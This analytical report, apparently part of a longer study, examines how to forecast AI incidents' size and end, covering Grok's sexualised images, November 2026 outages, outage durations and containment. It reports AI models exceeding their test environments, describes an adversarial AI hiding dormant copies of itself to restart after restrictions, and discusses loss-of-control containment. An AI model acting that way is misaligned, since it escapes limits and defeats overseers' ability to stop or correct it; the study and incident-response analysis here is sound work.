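On January 8, X limited image generation to paying users. AI Forensics found that these users had made 22% of the images until then. On January 14, xAI announced that it was blocking everyone on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). By then the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10%. Together, these figures give a rough series.

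| Period | Images per day | Share showing minimal attire | Such images per day | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 22–30 | 34,600 | about half | 17,300 | – |
| December 31–January 8 | 489,000 | about half | 244,000 | 14 |
| January 9–12 | 108,000 (estimated) | about half (assumed) | 54,000 | 0.22 |
| January 13–14 | 108,000 (estimated) | below 10% | below 10,800 | below 0.2 |

The factors compare daily averages because the periods differ in length. The estimate of 108,000 assumes that paying users kept making images at the same pace. Some people may have subscribed to keep their access, and others may have stopped once the investigations began. Even if the true volume was three times the estimate, the daily number of such images would still have fallen by 87%.

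On these figures, the rate rose 14-fold and then fell more than 20-fold, all in just over three weeks. Swings that large would be extreme even for a civil war, but the fall came after decisions by the company that ran the system.

### How well the Grok estimates agree

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 65%, or about 3 million over a slightly longer period. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 65% comes from a random sample of 20,000 images and has a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

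Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. The non-profit's 65% includes men and children. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people shown in minimal attire were women. Applying that share to the 65% would give about 53% for women alone, which would account for half of the gap. Conger and colleagues also describe their estimate as conservative.

The estimate for children is less precise. The non-profit found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but a sample of this size does not establish 23,000 as a minimum.

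The figure of 6,700 an hour from January 7 is fairly close to the estimate by Conger and colleagues. Over the nine days they cover, it would give 1.45 million images, about 20% below their estimate. The three estimates work out at 161,000, 200,000 and 273,000 images a day. They cover overlapping days and differ mainly in what they count, but a forecaster could easily mistake them for successive measurements and see steady escalation.

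By January 7, a forecaster could have estimated the total so far to within a factor of about two. The remaining harm depended on when X acted. Each further week at that rate would have added about 1.1 million images. X introduced its first broad limit on January 8.

### A long tail with no clear end

The block did not stop the images altogether. Fontana and colleagues sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27, 2026, and analysed 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people made on request. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations analysed. The daily share varied, with one peak slightly above 6%, and such images appeared throughout the period.

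Nine of the users making these requests accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so the rate could have changed noticeably if a few of them had given up or a few others had joined. Averaging over many users would make the tail look steadier than it was.

An incident can shrink by well over 90% and still have much of its final size ahead of it. If Grok was still posting about 108,000 images a day, 3% would be about 3,200 a day. At that rate, it would have added about a million images by early December 2026, more than half as many as the 1.8 million from the first nine days. Both the volume and the steady rate are assumptions, so the true figure could be far lower.

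Nobody can yet give an end date for the incident. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Ofcom, the British media regulator, was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It also cites a Reuters investigation that found Grok still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. The European Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, according to Vergnolle.

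All these counts cover only what Grok posted on X. The January limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that the material there was far more explicit, but no one has published an estimate of how much exists. Including the private images could raise the total slightly or multiply it.

X has published three annual risk reports under EU law, and Vergnolle found that none of them assesses Grok as a risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because each of its three variants is either part of X's service or closely related to it.

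The opposite error appears in the OECD's incident monitor, which has two entries dated January 23, 2026 for the same images: *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) and *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Both give a total of about 3 million, so a researcher who added up the sizes of all entries would count these images as about 6 million.

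### Models that acted outside their tests

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had exceeded the limits of their test environments during safety or security testing. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) gives the sequence.

| Date of disclosure | Source of the disclosure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | 1 |
| July 30 | Anthropic | 3 |
| August 5 | Meta | 1 |
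| August 5 | UK AI Security Institute (a government body) | 1 |
| A few days later | Researchers studying a model from Moonshot AI | 1 |

Counted by week, the disclosures cover one incident, then three, then three more. The first escalation factor would be 3, but it would measure growth in disclosures, not in the incidents themselves. One of Anthropic's three incidents had gone unnoticed for months, so it began well before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's statement may also have led other developers to search their own records. If so, one disclosure helped cause the next, even though the incidents did not spread.

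When the incident that went unnoticed for months was first reported, a forecaster would mostly have been estimating what had already happened. Forecasting from the early phase is possible only if someone notices the incident during that phase. Incidents that take a long time to discover are also the most likely to be missing from a list like this one, because some that began in the same months as those listed may still be undiscovered.

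There are seven incidents if each event counts separately, and four if events are grouped by the model's developer, because the UK institute's report also concerned a model from Anthropic. Treating them all as one incident would be hard to defend, since they involved different models and tests, and ending one would not have ended the others.

### A week of outages in November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, technical failures disrupted email, flights, banking and a government network in the United States. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to November 16, the highest weekly total in a year (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*).

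Many people online quickly blamed AI agents. On November 16 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. The next day, Fortune described bank accounts and airline tickets in a headline as "under attack from rogue AI". A forecaster who accepted that account would have seen a single incident spreading from one industry to another, with no known limit.

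The later explanations were more ordinary. The table combines details from Walker and from Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*.

| Outage | Date | Size | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email service | November 12 | 450 million users, for nearly a day | Two software bugs, one of them three months old |
| Federal Aviation Administration | November 13 | More than 12,000 cancelled flights | A router problem and older equipment |
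| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | No figure published | An internal software bug |
| United Airlines | November 16 | Fewer than 150 flights, for 30 minutes | An unspecified technology problem |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 | No figure published | A technical problem |

Officials ruled out cyberattacks. But AI may have contributed indirectly, because AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months and companies were rushing to repair them. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed repairs to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on such repairs alongside 3,000 of its own staff.

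The evidence for this link is strongest for the NSA and the banks, although Chase mentioned only an internal bug, which may or may not have come from a repair. It is weaker for the Federal Aviation Administration, which cited old equipment. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outages as a group to repairs on a larger scale than before. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages had very little in common and were the kind of cascading failure that has existed for decades.

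Three possible boundaries for the incident give three very different sizes:

- If a single AI attack had caused everything, the incident would include nearly 6 million problem reports, 450 million email users and more than 12,000 flights.
- If the incident covers only outages caused by hurried repairs for flaws that AI found, it includes the NSA and some banks, and nobody has published its size.
- If an AI system has to have caused the failure directly, there is no evidence of any AI incident at all.

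The 14-fold rise in Grok's output seems small compared with the difference between 6 million and zero. An ordinary forecast range would not cover this uncertainty, because it assumes that the forecaster knows which harms to count. A more honest forecast would give a separate range for each explanation, along with the probability that the explanation is right.

Wrong boundaries also produce meaningless escalation factors. A fault at a government agency disrupted more than 12,000 flights on Friday. By Monday that fault had ended, and a brief, unrelated fault at one airline disrupted fewer than 150. Combining the two days into one series would give a factor of about 0.01, which would look like a large recovery from a single incident.

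Several large outages close together are weaker evidence of a common cause than they seem. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Walker that people see patterns whether or not they exist. Walker reported three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. If three unrelated outages fall at random within 30 days, the chance that all three come within seven days of one another is 14%. In a month with the typical five, the chance that at least three do is about 69%.

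If repairs are causing the outages, the outages are separate incidents with a shared cause rather than one growing incident. A forecaster would then do better to predict how many new outages the repairs will cause than how far the existing ones will spread. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, expects repairs to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems, but he gives no date for the peak.

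### Where to draw the line

One workable rule is to count harms as a single incident if one fix would stop them all. By this rule, the faulty GPT-4o update was one incident, because restoring the previous version ended the problem for every user. The November outages were several incidents, because repairing a router in Arkansas did not fix Microsoft's email. Grok's images on X and those made in its private app would also count separately, because the January limits stopped only one of the two.

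The rule helps with forecasting because harms that share a fix also share an end date, so a single stopping rate makes sense for them. Mixing harms with different end dates would distort that rate, just as mixing storm and non-storm failures can distort the rate for power grids.

However, forecasters often learn which fix works only after someone tries it. On January 7, it was not obvious that limits on X would leave the app untouched. Some users of a forecast may also need to draw an incident's boundaries differently. An insurer that covers several banks would want to count all outages caused by hurried repairs as one incident, even if no single fix would end them, because the claims would arrive together.

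### What famous cases leave out

The Grok images and the GPT-4o update became famous partly because they were large, so they are a poor guide to how often incidents escalate. Suppose 1,000 incidents each cause 100 harms in their first hour. In the second hour, 100 of them grow tenfold, 100 shrink tenfold and 800 stay level. If journalists write only about incidents that cause at least 500 harms in an hour, every incident in the news will have an escalation factor of 10, although 900 of the 1,000 did not grow.

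A researcher can reduce this bias by ignoring everything that happened before an incident became known. In the example, the third-hour factors of the 100 famous incidents would be an unbiased sample, as long as coverage didn't change what happened next. For Grok, starting on January 2 removes the 14-fold rise and keeps the two falls. The incident then appears to have stayed at a high level for about a week before dropping sharply.

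But that correction introduces another problem, because publicity changes what happens next. X limited the feature after investigations in several countries and days of critical coverage. A similar fault that nobody wrote about might have continued for months at the same level. Famous incidents therefore probably grow faster before they become known, and end sooner afterwards, than incidents in general.

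An incident can also become well known because many people were exposed to it, even if it did not grow. The GPT-4o update did not escalate after its rollout was complete, but it became famous because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The same fault in a product with 10,000 users might have left no public trace. Of the four cases, only the Grok images have the counts needed to calculate escalation factors for harm. Even if that incident had been picked at random, one tenfold rise among three factors would be compatible with a true frequency of such rises anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

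Developers could provide a fairer sample from their own records. A company could list every fault from a given year that affected more than, say, 1,000 users, including those its engineers fixed before anyone outside noticed, and publish how many users each one affected every hour.

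## How AI incidents are stopped, and how fast

AI companies already publish when their services fail and when they recover. Outages are mild incidents, but they show how quickly a company can fix a fault in a system it runs itself. No single party can end a war that way, so the rate at which they are stopped looks like the largest difference between wars and AI incidents.

### How long outages last

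*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted on their status pages up to August 2024, for eight services including ChatGPT and Claude. The median time to resolve an incident ranged from 46 minutes for Anthropic's API to 79 minutes for ChatGPT. The mean times were two to four hours because a few incidents lasted much longer. Between 6% and 8% of incidents lasted more than a day.

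Outages in 2026 look similar. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, ChatGPT had a fault that lasted just under two hours on September 3, 2026, and Claude had one that lasted 19 minutes and another that lasted almost three hours.

The official start and end times are imprecise. On September 3, users were complaining on Downdetector before the companies posted anything. The official end may come after many users have service again, because the largest part of the official duration is usually the time engineers spend checking a repair they have already made.

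A forecaster can predict the end of an incident much better if they know whether engineers have found the cause. In a large ChatGPT outage on April 10, 2024, OpenAI needed 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the cause, 10 minutes to introduce a fix and 7 minutes to confirm it. The end was hard to predict until OpenAI found the cause, but by then it was close.

### Old outages are harder to end

Chu and colleagues give the share of incidents resolved within half an hour, 3 hours, 10 hours and 24 hours, which is enough to calculate a stopping rate for each stage. At OpenAI, 25.75% of incidents were unresolved after 3 hours and 7.66% after 10 hours. The average stopping rate over those seven hours is:

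1 − (7.66 ÷ 25.75)^(1/7) ≈ 0.16 per hour

| Time since the start | Stopping rate per hour, OpenAI | Stopping rate per hour, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 36% | 61% |
| Half an hour to 3 hours | 37% | 41% |
| 3 to 10 hours | 16% | 8% |
| 10 to 24 hours | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The longer an AI incident lasts, the less likely it is to end soon, and this chance falls steeply, as it does in civil wars. A new incident at OpenAI has a 92% chance of ending within ten hours, but one that has already lasted ten hours has a 79% chance of lasting more than a day.

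The lowest rates are uncertain. The published percentages and counts imply that only 33 entries for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic were unresolved after ten hours. They also imply that Chu and colleagues counted an incident once for each service it affected, so some of those entries describe the same event. This uncertainty is too small to explain the fall from the early rates.

Engineers fix the easy faults first, so difficult ones make up a growing share of those that remain, even if no individual fault becomes harder to repair as it ages. Storms may similarly explain some of the long cascades in power grids. A forecaster who could recognise a difficult fault at the start could predict a long outage without waiting ten hours.

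### Slower repairs inside Microsoft

Status pages may make repairs look faster than they are. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records of 156 severe incidents in a service that runs AI models for customers. A quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May. On OpenAI's status page, a quarter of incidents took more than about 3 hours.

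The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the Microsoft study left out minor incidents and measured duration from when the fault began rather than from when the company first mentioned it. Even so, the tenfold gap is a reason not to assume that a serious AI fault normally lasts an hour.

The same records show how the incidents ended:

| What engineers did | Share of incidents |
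|---|---|
| Only monitored the problem | 48% |
| Made an urgent change to code or settings | 28% |
| Added computing capacity | 10% |
| Restarted machines | 9% |
| Sent traffic elsewhere | 4% |
| Deleted a deployment | 1% |

Ranganathan and colleagues explain that when a problem was temporary or corrected itself, engineers monitored it without intervening. Almost half of these severe incidents therefore ended without containment, so a high stopping rate is not always evidence that a company can stop an incident when it wants to.

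In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared incidents at Microsoft from 2020 to 2024 and found that those involving generative AI took 72% longer to fix, on average, than others. One reason is that automatic monitors detected a smaller share of them, so people had to report more. This was especially true of incidents in which a model gave bad answers, which made up 14.5% of the severe incidents examined.

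Outages are therefore a favourable case, because everybody notices when a chatbot stops working. Wrong advice given in a confident tone is harder to notice, since the chatbot may seem to be working perfectly. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for days, although OpenAI needed only about 24 hours to replace it after deciding to.

### What a company can switch off

Engineers can often contain a fault before they understand it. Chen and colleagues found that errors in code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents they studied, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers on call preferred quicker methods, such as rolling back to an earlier version, though each method has limits.

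| Measure | What it stops | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the previous version | The faulty version, for every user of the hosted service | Faults that the previous version shares |
| Switching off a feature | That feature in one product | The same model in other products |
| Revoking access | Particular accounts or customers | New accounts, and models from other companies |
| Shutting down the service | Everything the company hosts | Copies on other people's computers |
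| Removing a model from a download site | New downloads from that site | Every copy already downloaded |

How far a fault initially spreads depends on how well a company separates its systems. In the Microsoft study, 96% of incidents affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model. Counting each incident once, about 54% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, and about 3% of OpenAI's affected all four. Chu and colleagues give 72% for Anthropic because their method counts the incidents that affected all three services three times.

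The last row of the table shows the clearest limit of containment. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without its developer. Notebookcheck points out that some models are now small enough to run on a phone with no internet connection. The developer of such a model cannot shut it down or tell how many copies are in use. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the people who misuse the old one have no reason to install it.

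Downloaded copies affect the end date of an incident more than its size. Suppose that 1,000 people use a faulty model and that each has a 10% chance of deleting it in any week. The average copy lasts ten weeks, but the last one is typically deleted after about 70. Since the weekly harm shrinks by 10% each week, most of it comes early, and the total is still predictable. The forecast fails if the few people who never delete the model also do the most damage with it.

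### Incidents that begin large

A fast response helps less when an incident starts with millions of people. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Even if each opened it only once a week, over 5 million people would use it in an average hour. At that rate, a fault that affected everyone who opened ChatGPT would reach about 7 million people in 79 minutes, the median length of a ChatGPT incident. An error that started with one case and doubled every hour would take more than 22 hours to reach 5 million cases an hour.

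When a fault harms the same number of people every hour, its final size is uncertain only because its duration is. About 73% of OpenAI's incidents lasted between half an hour and ten hours. A forecaster who knew the hourly harm exactly, but nothing about the cause, would therefore need a range whose top is 20 times its bottom to cover about three-quarters of the outcomes.

Sometimes the AI company can't stop an incident itself. ICTbusiness describes how failures at cloud providers can spread to the AI services that depend on them. An Amazon fault on October 20, 2025 led to more than 315,000 problem reports in the United States. In such cases the stopping rate depends on engineers at another firm, and several AI services can fail and recover together.

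### Whether larger incidents draw a stronger response

Large civil wars tend to subside, unlike large wars between states. AI incidents would resemble civil wars in this respect if people responded more forcefully as the harm grew.

The response may matter more in an AI incident than in a war. Clauset and colleagues argue that fighting is hard to escalate year after year, because each side must keep building new capacity or take resources away from civilians. A faulty model can cause more harm without any such effort, so little except the response will limit the harm unless the model runs out of users.

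The outage data don't show larger incidents ending sooner. ChatGPT was one of the most heavily used of the eight services, but its incidents had a longer median duration than those of the other seven. This is weak evidence either way, because it compares different services rather than small and large incidents within one service, and a large system may have more difficult faults. A fair test would compare the stopping rates of incidents with the same cause but different numbers of users.

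Beyond a single company, the strength of the response depends on whether anyone decides that an incident is serious enough. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed criteria for when an incident should lead to an international response. Here "escalation" means passing an incident to a higher authority, not an increase in harm. An assessor works through eight questions:

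1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the rules' scope, as military uses may be?
3. Does it call for action before any harm is confirmed, for example because someone has stolen a model's weights?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be judged together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
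7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider danger?

Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten cases. Five qualified for an international response: a cyber-espionage campaign, the Grok images, psychological harm from chatbots and two Russian influence operations. Two led only to an alert, and the criteria ruled out the other three.

One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Another was a school shooting in which AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause. OpenAI had allegedly not told the authorities about the attacker's violent conversations. The last was a military system for choosing targets, which was outside the scope.

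The Grok images and the psychological harm were difficult for a different reason. Each image or conversation seemed too minor on its own, and they met the criteria only when many were grouped together. Even then, neither case scored above 3 on a five-point scale for any single type of harm, while the threshold was 4. The paper still lists both as successes, on the grounds that their combined severity was high enough. That judgement is sensible, but other assessors could apply the same criteria and reach the opposite result.

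Existing laws may trigger a response even later. Gomez and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado warn that by then it may be too late to intervene. This is a serious flaw for stolen weights, which can be contained only before copies spread.

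In the most dangerous incidents, people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear point at which such an incident should set off an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them. Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* also wanted thresholds agreed in advance.

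Governments have begun to plan for AI incidents. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But until a government has responded to several such incidents, forecasters have no record from which to estimate how quickly it would act or how its response would grow with the incident.

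### When the response does harm

Stopping an AI system can hurt the people who rely on it, and the alarm that prompts the shutdown may be false. Chen and colleagues found that 11% of generative AI incidents at Microsoft were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. At that rate, a company that shut down a model at every alarm would do so needlessly about one time in nine.

The most drastic measures could do more damage than the incident itself. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers shutting down networks, data centres and even the power supply to stop an AI system that nobody controls. He acknowledges that losing power could cut off life-support equipment. He proposes making supplies of food, medicine and power more robust and preparing governments to keep working, which would reduce the damage and make officials more willing to order a shutdown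 when one is needed. A forecast of final size should state whether it includes harm from the response, because that harm could be most of the total in a case like this.

Automated repair carries a different risk. Boris Tane, who has founded a company to develop the idea, proposes that AI agents should deal with software faults first and call a person only when they are stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) worries that the agents will keep trying, make a difficult fault worse and leave people to fix both the original fault and the problems the agents added. Engineers might even have to fight agents that keep making changes.

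Repeated repairs would also make the final size harder to forecast. Each attempt can raise or lower the harm, which widens the forecast range, as calculated earlier. An agent that tried a new repair every 15 minutes would make 32 attempts in eight hours.

Hochstein's warning is a prediction, and he expects agents to repair many faults. The danger also depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Ranganathan and colleagues want to automate restarts and traffic rerouting, which follow fixed rules. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Such a cut-off acts once and then waits, so it shortens the incident without adding a long series of new decisions.

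### Opponents that adapt

Gruetzemacher bases the choice of response on whether anything is resisting the effort to stop the incident. In an accidental incident, such as one caused by a faulty update, nothing is, and the incident ends when someone breaks the link that keeps it going, for example by disconnecting agents that are reacting to one another. In an adversarial incident, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. It might hide inactive copies of itself and restart them when the restrictions end.

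Human attackers can adapt too. In the espionage campaign included in the tests by Gomez and colleagues, a state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but a group that loses access to one company's model can still try another or run a downloaded one.

An early fall in harm is less reassuring when the opponent can adapt. Suppose a company closes 90% of the accounts behind a fraud, and activity on the remaining accounts doubles every day. The fraud will return to its old level in a little over three days. A forecaster who treated the first day's fall as the end of the incident would miss almost all of the later harm.

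Gruetzemacher replies that even a very capable system depends on computers, networks and electricity, so people can stop it without outwitting it. He adds that they must remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, or the incident will start again. His argument is based on how such systems work and has not been tested in a real case. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

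It is also unclear how quickly responders should increase the pressure. Gruetzemacher recommends raising it in planned stages against an adversarial system. Clauset and colleagues suggest that gradual increases in Western aid to Ukraine may have kept Russia from escalating dramatically. But software can copy itself in minutes, whereas a state needs months to raise an army, so pauses between stages could help the system more than the responders.

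### The end of spread and the end of harm

The CrowdStrike update stopped spreading long before the harm it caused ended. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages, which can end on different dates: containing the incident, regaining control of the system, repairing the technical damage and repairing the damage to society.

Their case of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, shows how far apart these dates can be. Security researchers got into an exposed database in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million digital keys for accessing accounts. Closing the database stops further leaks, and cancelling the keys makes any stolen ones useless, but anyone who had already copied the email addresses could still use them for fraud. A forecaster should therefore give one range for the number of people reached and another for the harm they will suffer.

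Some AI harms don't end, so a forecast of their final size could never be tested. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition because it has no clear start, no single cause to remove and no end. They propose watching for unusual increases, as banks do with fraud losses. A forecaster could then estimate next month's rate and check the estimate when the month ends.
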